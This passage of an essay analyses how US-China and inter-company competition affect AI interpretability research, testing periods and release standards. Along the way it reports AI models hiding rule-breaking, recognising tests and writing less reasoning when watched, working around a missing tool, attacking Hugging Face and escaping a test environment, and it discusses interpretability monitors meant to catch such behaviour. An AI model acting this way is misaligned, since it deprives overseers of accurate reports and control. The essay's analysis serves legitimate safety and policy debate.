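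Competition's role in this is harder to judge. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, accuses OpenAI of choosing a commercial edge over safety, but OpenAI denies that architecture explains the decline. Kahn finds a clear commercial motive for using less computing, since businesses are complaining about their AI bills, but that motive doesn't depend on China. Rivalry with China adds a separate motive to make reasoning less visible, because written reasoning helps outsiders copy a model.

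### Whether simple models have to be worse

People were arguing about whether interpretable models are less accurate long before chains of thought existed. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She was writing mainly about tabular data, such as a bank's records of income and missed payments, where each column already means something to a person. She argued that simple models often do about as well as opaque ones on such data when it has been carefully prepared.

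One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. Rudin also pointed out that a company can make money from a secret formula and has little reason to look for a simple rule that anyone could copy.

The argument doesn't carry over directly to language models. A column labelled "missed payments" is meaningful before a model uses it, but a fragment of a word means little by itself, and a language model has to form its own concepts from billions of such fragments. No readable substitute is available, so the only choice is whether to study the opaque network.

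Rudin's other argument applies more widely. An analyst who can see how a model reaches its answers will notice mistakes in the data or the method and can correct them in the next version. A hospital model might rate patients with a dangerous condition as low-risk because doctors had always treated them urgently. It could score very well on past records, and only someone who examined its reasoning would realise that relying on it would send the wrong patients home.

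Buyers such as lenders, who may have to explain their decisions by law, create a market for explanations, and rivalry between suppliers should lead them to serve it. But a lender needs a defensible reason for each refusal, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing that a network contains no harmful behaviour. Competition will tend to supply as much understanding as the customer's lawyers ask for. (Armed forces are another possible buyer, with different needs.)

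### What laboratories found by looking inside

Interpretability can also help developers find faults in large models. While Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, its researchers sampled transcripts and searched the model's internal activations for patterns linked to deception, rule-breaking and similar concepts. They picked out the transcripts where a pattern was unusually strong, had another model sort them, and read the most worrying ones.

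In one case, a task required the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a pattern linked to guilt became active as it planned this. Its solution was valid, so ordinary training would have rewarded it. Anthropic worried that this could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represented as moral. The company fixed some of the training problems it found in the search.

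A flawed task wastes computing and can teach a model bad habits that have to be removed later, so a tool that finds such tasks might save more time and computing than it uses. Anthropic hasn't published how much time the search saved, or whether a check that used less computing would have found the same bugs. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) offers more direct evidence of a benefit. It identified meaningful directions in the numbers that models use for latent reasoning, and adjusting the numbers along those directions improved the models' performance without retraining. The largest model had 8 billion parameters (the values that training sets), so it's uncertain whether the method would help a frontier system. If it did, the shift away from written reasoning would make mechanistic interpretability more commercially valuable, because developers would need it to improve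 reasoning that they could no longer read.

Finding a fault during training is different from using the findings to decide whether to release a model. In 2025, Anthropic included mechanistic interpretability tools in its pre-release tests for the first time, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. In February 2026, it suppressed internal patterns in Claude Opus 4.6 linked to recognising that the model was being tested, then repeated some of its behavioural tests.

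In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Researchers also studied incidents in which early versions of the model had broken rules and tried to hide it. Patterns linked to concealment and manipulation were active during these incidents, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

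Neither finding determined who could use the model. Anthropic judged that 29% was low enough, together with its other evidence, for it to understand reasonably well how the model behaves in unusual situations. It withheld Mythos Preview from the general public largely because of the model's skill at hacking. The findings about concealment came from early versions, and Anthropic responded by changing how it trained the model.

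The 24-hour review comes closest to a real release standard, because nobody outside a small testing group could use the model as a coding agent until research leaders had seen the results. Interpretability researchers took part, and one test used a version of the model whose awareness of being tested had been suppressed. The reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. They missed the most worrying behaviours, which were discovered only after employees had started using the model. The short deadline kept the delay small, but Anthropic partly blames it for what the review missed, because it led the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

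Astra's case is similar in that OpenAI learned before release that it could see less of the model's reasoning but released the model anyway. It is now investigating ways of monitoring a model's internal numbers instead. Anthropic has already made such monitoring fairly routine and used it again for Claude Opus 4.7, the model it released after Mythos Preview.

### What competition would pay for

A company racing against others will pay for interpretability that helps it build a better model sooner. Tools that find faulty training tasks do this, and any method of improving a model by editing its internal numbers would too. Companies will also pay for monitoring that protects them from incidents they would be held responsible for. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank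 that Kahn consulted, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. OpenAI has since said that it is investing heavily in monitoring chains of thought in real time.

Laboratories have much less incentive to search thoroughly for rare faults. A laboratory that spends three months searching and finds nothing has lost three months. If it does find a serious fault, repairs take even longer, while a rival that never looked is already selling its model. The search makes commercial sense only if the fault would have cost the laboratory more than the delay, and the laboratory bears only part of the harm when a disaster spreads. Competing laboratories are therefore more likely to keep using tools that find faults quickly than tools that can show no faults remain.

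Companies gave up nothing to provide legible reasoning when it made their models more capable, but they have begun to lose it now that models can do more without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If every company had to keep its models' reasoning legible, none would lose ground to the others by doing so. A standard that only American companies adopted would still put them at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors, and the larger the savings from latent reasoning, the harder that standard would be to keep.

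## Whether a national lead buys time for interpretability research

A standard that binds only American companies would make them lose ground to Chinese ones, but a country that is well ahead can give up some of its lead. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei argues that the United States should preserve a lead over China by restricting the sale of advanced chips, and use part of that lead to find out how AI models work before anyone builds extremely powerful ones. If he is right, a close race is bad for interpretable AI, but a large American lead could help it.

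### Amodei's argument and his own dates

Amodei argues that export controls, if the US government enforces them well, can keep democracies one or two years ahead of China. They can then use part of that lead to delay the most powerful systems until interpretability is better established, and still build them before China does. He thinks a year or two could decide whether the tools work in time, because the field moves fast. A year before the essay, he notes, researchers could not trace a model's thoughts or pick out millions of concepts inside it. Without export controls, he expects, both countries will reach powerful AI at the same time, and geopolitical incentives "will make any slowdown at all essentially impossible".

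A two-year lead would not close the gap he forecasts between powerful AI and reliable interpretability tools. He expects the tools in 2030 to 2035, three to nine years after powerful AI. Using the whole lead would shorten the gap to between one and seven years, and he proposed using only part of it. If Anthropic meets its separate goal of detecting most model problems by 2027, a one-year lead would cover the gap.

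A lead of this size therefore matters most if the tools would otherwise arrive up to two years too late. It is unnecessary if they would arrive on time and too short if they would be five years late. The dates have moved a little since 2025. In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. Counting from that year, tools that arrive between 2030 and 2035 would be two to seven years late.

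In a footnote, Amodei himself was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries could slow down, given how much money AI is worth, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The argument is therefore partly circular, because companies would give interpretability research more time only after it had produced evidence of danger.

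### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. According to a December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, this probably understates the lead by about two months, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out.

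The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates the American lead from computing power. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Given how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months of this through distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, so the estimate of its effect could be well off.

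Amodei gave a figure in the same range in November 2026, when he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So the actual lead only just reaches the bottom of the range he assumed in 2025. Anthropic's policy paper still mentions a lead of 12 to 24 months, but as one the United States could "lock in" by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation.

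The chip controls seem to explain part of the lead. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint, and a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and has long campaigned for the controls, so it is not a neutral source. On this point, though, its account is consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate, in which computing power accounts for the whole lead.

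A one-month delay might allow more than a month's usual progress on interpretability if the developer moves people and chips onto that research while it waits. Suppose the tools would normally be ready G months after the model, the developer delays the model by D months, and research during the delay runs r times as fast as usual. The tools are ready in time if rD is at least G. The table shows how fast the research would have to go for each length of lead if the United States used its whole lead for the delay.

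| Lead spent | Pace needed if the tools would be three years late | Pace needed if they would be one year late |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 times normal | 1.7 times normal |
| 13 months | 2.8 times normal | normal |
| 24 months | 1.5 times normal | normal |

Nobody has measured how much faster interpretability research would go with more staff and chips. It seems possible for a well-funded field to work 70% faster for seven months, but quintupling its pace at short notice seems unlikely, since somebody has to train the new researchers.

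The American advantage in computing power may be more useful than the months of lead it has produced so far. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months is a little over three months per doubling. On that rough conversion, American laboratories could give half of their computing power to safety research, including interpretability, and their lead would eventually shrink by only about three months. Parrack (2026) makes a similar argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He puts the national advantage in computing power at 9 to 1, and estimates that one leading American laboratory, with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On this view, the United States could fall back while it improved safety and security, and later regain its lead, as long as it kept its advantage in chips.

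Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if China can steal a model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets) or copy an American laboratory's methods almost immediately. A company therefore has to protect its lead before it can safely use it, and Parrack doesn't think the laboratories are on course to keep out a determined state.

How the United States gets its lead also matters. Suppose both countries would reach powerful AI in 2029. If export controls hold China back until 2031, American companies can wait until then without falling behind, and interpretability researchers gain two years. If the United States instead sprints and gets there in 2027, it also leads by two years, but waiting for China only brings the date back to 2029. Researchers would at least have those two years to study the powerful model itself, which has some value because weak models can be poor subjects.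 Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 to work on the risks of misaligned models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" of insight by comparison.

### What happens to the lead when American companies wait

In Amodei's argument, each month of delay uses up a month of the national lead. ChinaTalk disputes this, arguing that Chinese laboratories would also slow down if American laboratories did. The article compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. They learn from the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, buy training material after its price has fallen, and pick up ideas from blog posts, gossip and spying.

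In the article's example, access to American models gives Chinese laboratories about six months of progress. If American companies wait six months longer to release each new model, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries may hardly change.

A national lead leaves more room for delaying releases than for slowing development. According to the article, limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, would likely take away part of the US lead but not all of it. Longer waits before release would probably preserve the actual US lead and might even widen it. A six-month wait would also help meet the release standard by giving researchers six months to inspect the finished model. But it would not reduce how far understanding trails capability, because the company could keep building and using stronger models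 in the meantime.

The six months is an assumption, although it is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for distillation. American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that reduction lasts, Chinese laboratories will gain less from each American release, so withholding one will slow them less. It probably won't last, according to the article. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a customer who uses a model to write code can still see the code and most of the steps the model took, even if the company hides the model's reasoning. Stolen weights are a separate problem, because a thief doesn't have to wait for a release.

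Even with these doubts, the argument weakens the claim that any American delay shortens the lead over China by the same number of months. It applies only while Chinese laboratories are following American ones. If they caught up, they would have less to copy and less reason to slow down when American companies did. Amodei thinks restraint becomes impossible in that situation.

### What companies did with their pauses in 2026

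A lead only makes it possible to spend time on understanding. Several events in 2026 show what companies chose to do.

In February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, which would have automatically used up some of any lead it had. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a critic's list that describes the policy's third version as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei's essay follows the same logic, that only those in front are in a position to show restraint. But the competitor in Anthropic's policy could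 as easily be OpenAI as a Chinese laboratory.

Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic was worried mainly about the model's skill at hacking, and the delay improved defences against the model more than understanding of it. Selected partners used the time to repair their software. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025.

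OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in August after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that the company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The tests gave OpenAI reasons to trust its methods less, because Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If that account is right, OpenAI had time to learn how little it could tell about the model, but did not raise its standard for release in response.

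OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and then cancelled a release over safety concerns. These were responses to failures, so they are weak evidence of how a company would choose to use a lead. Parrack infers from them that a steadier pace might take no longer overall if it avoided the accidents, forced pauses and failed training runs that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

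Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model comes closest to what Amodei had proposed. On 30 November, he announced that the company had pushed back the start of pretraining, the long first stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wanted the company to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety".

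Amodei said the delay's two main purposes were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment with human intentions. The paragraph announcing it, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, doesn't mention interpretability. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It also reports that Anthropic now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is reviewing its training environments and data. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the transfers are to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000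 internal security problems.

Some of that work may be interpretability under another name. A review of training environments is an obvious use for the kind of internal search that found faulty tasks in Mythos Preview's training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still lists "how well we can look inside it" among the things that determine whether people lose control of a model. But in 2025 he wanted to buy time for interpretability and mentioned other safety techniques in a footnote, whereas in September 2026 he hoped for "an extra year or two" to advance alignment. Securing the weights first makes sense if Parrack is right that a lead that can be stolen is no lead at all, but it leaves less of a six-week delay for studying the model.

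A smaller measure at Anthropic gives human researchers time to study a new model's properties, as Mynavi News notes. For 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make the next generation more capable, although safety and security research can go ahead. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability. Two weeks is a considerable improvement on the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for its review of Mythos Preview, but Amodei calls the measure an experiment, and the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

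Outsiders can't easily check the longer delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would have used its chips for later stages of training at that point anyway. Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company released new models in September and November, so customers saw no interruption.

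A six-week delay would use about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. If the tools would otherwise be a year late, interpretability research would have to run at almost nine times its normal pace during the delay to catch up. The national lead would have allowed a much longer pause, which suggests that something other than competition with China limited the delay to six weeks. In the same paragraph, Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would give up a large part of any lead over a domestic rival. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left when it most wants to stop and work on alignment.

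If one American company pauses for seven months, it may stay level with China, but it will fall behind the American companies that didn't pause. The companies could therefore use the national lead to gain time only by slowing down together. Amodei's September essay calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, but he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. More export controls could lengthen the lead over China, but they would not ease the competition among American companies.

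### How much lead would be enough

The government's support may depend on a lead that nobody has specified. Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When she asked people there how far ahead the country had to be before it could slow down, none had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei's wording can be read the same way. He writes that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" over China, and wants to keep that lead "as large as possible".

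The time a country can give to interpretability research is its lead minus the lead it insists on keeping. If Washington is seven months ahead and insists on staying six ahead, it has one month for the research. If export controls raise the lead to 18 months and officials then decide that they need all 18, it has none. Amodei's argument assumes that the required lead stays the same while the actual lead grows. Qian thinks that fear of losing determines how much of a lead people want, so better figures won't settle how much is enough.

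Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. Her evidence is that people keep announcing that China is catching up, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown its models behind. These people also cite other Chinese strengths, many of which she thinks have little bearing on a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories lack. They also cite prominent researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

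President Trump treated the US lead over China as a reason to keep going. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that the United States was ahead and couldn't afford to lose its lead.

A company with a strong interest in safety can decide that a limited lead is enough, as Anthropic did when it postponed its training run while it believed that American companies were at most 6 to 12 months ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, summarises Amodei's answer to people who cite China when they object to safety rules. Amodei says that the United States has other ways to restrain China, that it has to weigh the worry about China against the need for safety, and that its lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Qian's objection is about Washington, however, and it still holds there. An agreed figure, such as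 a promise to act once Chinese models were a stated number of months behind, would answer it directly, but neither Amodei nor the people Qian spoke to offered one.

### How China responds

China's reaction could also shorten the time a lead buys. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would respond if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop this objection in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as those who want to race for it assume, a rival that sees the United States pulling ahead has a strong reason to race harder, or even to start a conflict before the United States gains that advantage. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a policy that doubles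 both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader no more careful than before.

On export controls, at least, Anthropic replies that China launched its large programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the United States restricted sales, so the controls can't have caused them. The controls may have made Beijing more determined, but that is of limited use without the machines for making advanced chips. This reply is more convincing about China's ability to race than about its desire to. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't yet set on racing to superintelligence, American policy could still provoke it into doing so.

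Parts of the Chinese press have been hostile to pacing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An analysis from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, written before the pacing essays, interpreted an earlier Anthropic initiative as part of a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position. It also said the arrangement under discussion would need both countries to take part.

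The charge of containment has some truth. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he would limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. To Beijing, the offer looks like a slowdown that the United States can stop whenever it likes, together with restrictions that stay in place. But the rules Amodei proposes would bind American companies first, and a plan designed only to hold China back would not need to delay Anthropic's own model. He also welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September.

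Anthropic argues that a large American lead makes China more willing to discuss safety, because the United States negotiates from strength. It offers no case in which this has happened with AI, and the comments in the Global Times suggest the opposite. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works on forecasting at the AI Futures Project, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

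Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how late interpretability tools will arrive. If one extra year of work is enough, the United States can use its own lead to provide it, even without China's goodwill, as long as US companies slow down together. If the work takes five years or more, only an agreement with China could provide enough time, and export controls could lose researchers more time than they gain if they make Beijing less willing to sign one.

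## Whether rivalry between countries or between companies shortens testing

An American company afraid of losing customers has more reason to watch its American competitors than its Chinese ones. The best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American frontier, while the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, commentators often blame China when an American laboratory cuts its testing short.

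Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, described that pressure in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* in September 2026, after the heads of the main American laboratories had called for a slowdown. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the call for restraint. None of this depends on China, though Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might not slow down too.

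Release dates and testing periods would be better evidence than what executives say. The time between finishing a model and releasing it should fall after Chinese advances if Chinese progress shortens testing, and after American releases if domestic competition does. Comparing companies with different customers would also help, because a cheap Chinese model threatens a company that sells to price-conscious businesses more than one that sells to the US government. Companies seldom publish how long their testers had, so most of the evidence comes from leaks and public statements.

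A Chinese company can also be an ordinary competitor. If an American laboratory hurries because DeepSeek offers a similar model for less money, it would presumably hurry just as much if DeepSeek were Canadian. Rivalry between the two countries explains the haste only if the competitor's nationality matters, for example because the laboratory's directors fear Chinese power or their own government urges them to hurry.

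### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Users compared R1 with the best American models, and DeepSeek said it had cost far less to train. DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, and the share prices of several large technology companies fell sharply.

A week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly linked his company's release dates to the Chinese model. According to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, he promised on X to deliver much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases." The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* took this to mean that OpenAI would release some products sooner than planned.

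Altman gave a commercial reason. He praised what DeepSeek could deliver "for the price" and called it "invigorating to have a new competitor". He didn't mention national security in the quoted post.

It is also unclear whether the change shortened testing. The technology site BGR guessed that Altman was referring to o3, a model OpenAI had already unveiled. A company can release a model a week early without making it less safe if the model has passed its tests and is only waiting for a launch event, but if testers still need that week, they will have to skip some of their work. OpenAI's schedule from before 20 January and the dates on which testers received each model would show which happened.

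### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes had less than a week by 2025. A week may be long enough to run automated tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result by studying the model's internals.

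According to City AM, OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), which retells the same report, stresses open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. The testers knew how much time they had, but not necessarily why OpenAI's leaders had set the deadline.

The timing doesn't settle the question either, because the two measurements of testing time were taken two years apart. Between GPT-4's release and the report, DeepSeek became a serious competitor, but so did several American companies. R1 had been out for less than three months when the report appeared. If testing had already shrunk to a few weeks during 2024, R1 can't have been the main cause, whereas a sudden fall after January 2025 would be decent evidence that it was.

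OpenAI's own explanation is partly technical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, appeared a few days after the Financial Times report. It says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes with much less new training, so the company needs tests it can repeat quickly. Every model covered by the policy goes through automated tests, and experts carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated results are valid. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to this policy.

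A short test can be enough for a model that differs little from the previous one, because much of the earlier evidence still applies. This explains how OpenAI could test faster, but not why it chose to release models so often.

By late 2026, however, OpenAI had added safety requirements. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before employees can use it for practical work and again before the public can. The company also checks how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. It acknowledges that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

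OpenAI dates these changes to July, when its models attacked Hugging Face. Chinese competition had not eased. JPMorgan judged that the open-weight models Chinese companies released that summer were close to the American frontier and much cheaper to run (quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Global Times). If Chinese progress alone determined how long OpenAI tested its models, its reviews should have become shorter.

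OpenAI's own accident seems to have influenced it more. Competitive pressure within the US may also have eased somewhat, because the heads of its main American competitors were calling for restraint at the same time. All of this relies on OpenAI's own account, which describes the stages of review but not how many days testers now have.

Chinese laboratories may release their models sooner after training than American ones do. The December article in ChinaTalk contains some evidence of this, but such a difference would not show that rivalry with the United States makes them careless. Chinese laboratories also compete with one another, and a free model attracts less attention once a better free model is available. Their models may also need less testing if American models with similar abilities have already been in use for months. An American company that holds a model back for months may spend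 some of that time using it internally rather than testing it.

### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework more explicitly ties the company's release standard to competitors' conduct. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, a clause on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires in the same area. The clause covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

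OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Neither document names a country, so a release by xAI could trigger the clause as easily as one by DeepSeek.

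Still, Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the argument for the clause is most persuasive for such models. Anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. If the model then gives a criminal nine-tenths of the help that OpenAI's model could, OpenAI prevents little additional harm by refusing to help.

The same argument fails when the danger comes from the model itself. Another company's uncontrollable model doesn't make OpenAI's safer to release, because a second system that escapes control adds to the danger. Interpretability is most useful against these failures, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards against both misaligned models and malicious users, and the clause doesn't distinguish between them. But the requirement not to increase the overall risk should stop OpenAI from relaxing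 its precautions against a misaligned model just because a competitor has none.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else may lower their safeguards, although OpenAI says the condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and the other developer's rated 3, OpenAI could reduce its own to 4. If the other developer then dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can ignore a careless competitor that is too far behind to win, but under OpenAI's clause such a competitor can still lower the leader's standard if its model is dangerous enough.

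The Decoder noted that the new policy came shortly after the reports of shorter testing. But the clause can't explain those reports, because the testers were describing tests OpenAI ran before it announced the policy. The clause also may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

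### China as an argument against regulation

Rivalry between the two countries could lower release standards by discouraging regulation, even if no laboratory hurried because of China. Opponents of government requirements to test or explain models often argue that such requirements would help China win.

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, made this argument on 15 September 2026. He said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi. President Trump also cited the American lead over China when he answered Amodei's essay. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but also stressed staying ahead of China. Bessent's position leaves much more room for rules on testing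 than Johnson's does, although a moratorium is a far bigger step than a requirement to test models before release.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes how companies cited competition with China to oppose antitrust and privacy rules before chatbots became popular. In 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, twelve former security officials warned in a letter that antitrust bills could harm the United States in its competition with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies.

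AI Now also points out that China was tightening its data protection laws at the time and enforcing antitrust rules against Alibaba and Tencent. American companies were therefore wrong to describe their Chinese competitors as unregulated.

Later campaigns targeted rules for AI models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, a group funded by Meta made a similar argument against a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration that year mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

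These examples show that companies use the argument, but not that it changes what lawmakers do. Biden explicitly rejected it in his 2021 order on competition, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was not to tolerate domestic ones. California later passed SB 53 despite years of warnings about China. The law requires large developers to publish safety policies and report on how they protect their models.

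Even when a decision follows a Chinese advance, the advance may not be the cause. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had rescinded the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, before Washington had time to react to it.

Companies would still oppose costly rules if China had no AI industry, and would presumably warn about jobs or innovation instead. The effect of national rivalry is therefore only the extra influence companies gain by mentioning China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, believes that influence is large, and told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, mentioning China also helps people who want export controls or tighter security at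 laboratories, so it doesn't always favour looser rules.

### How much of the race is rhetoric

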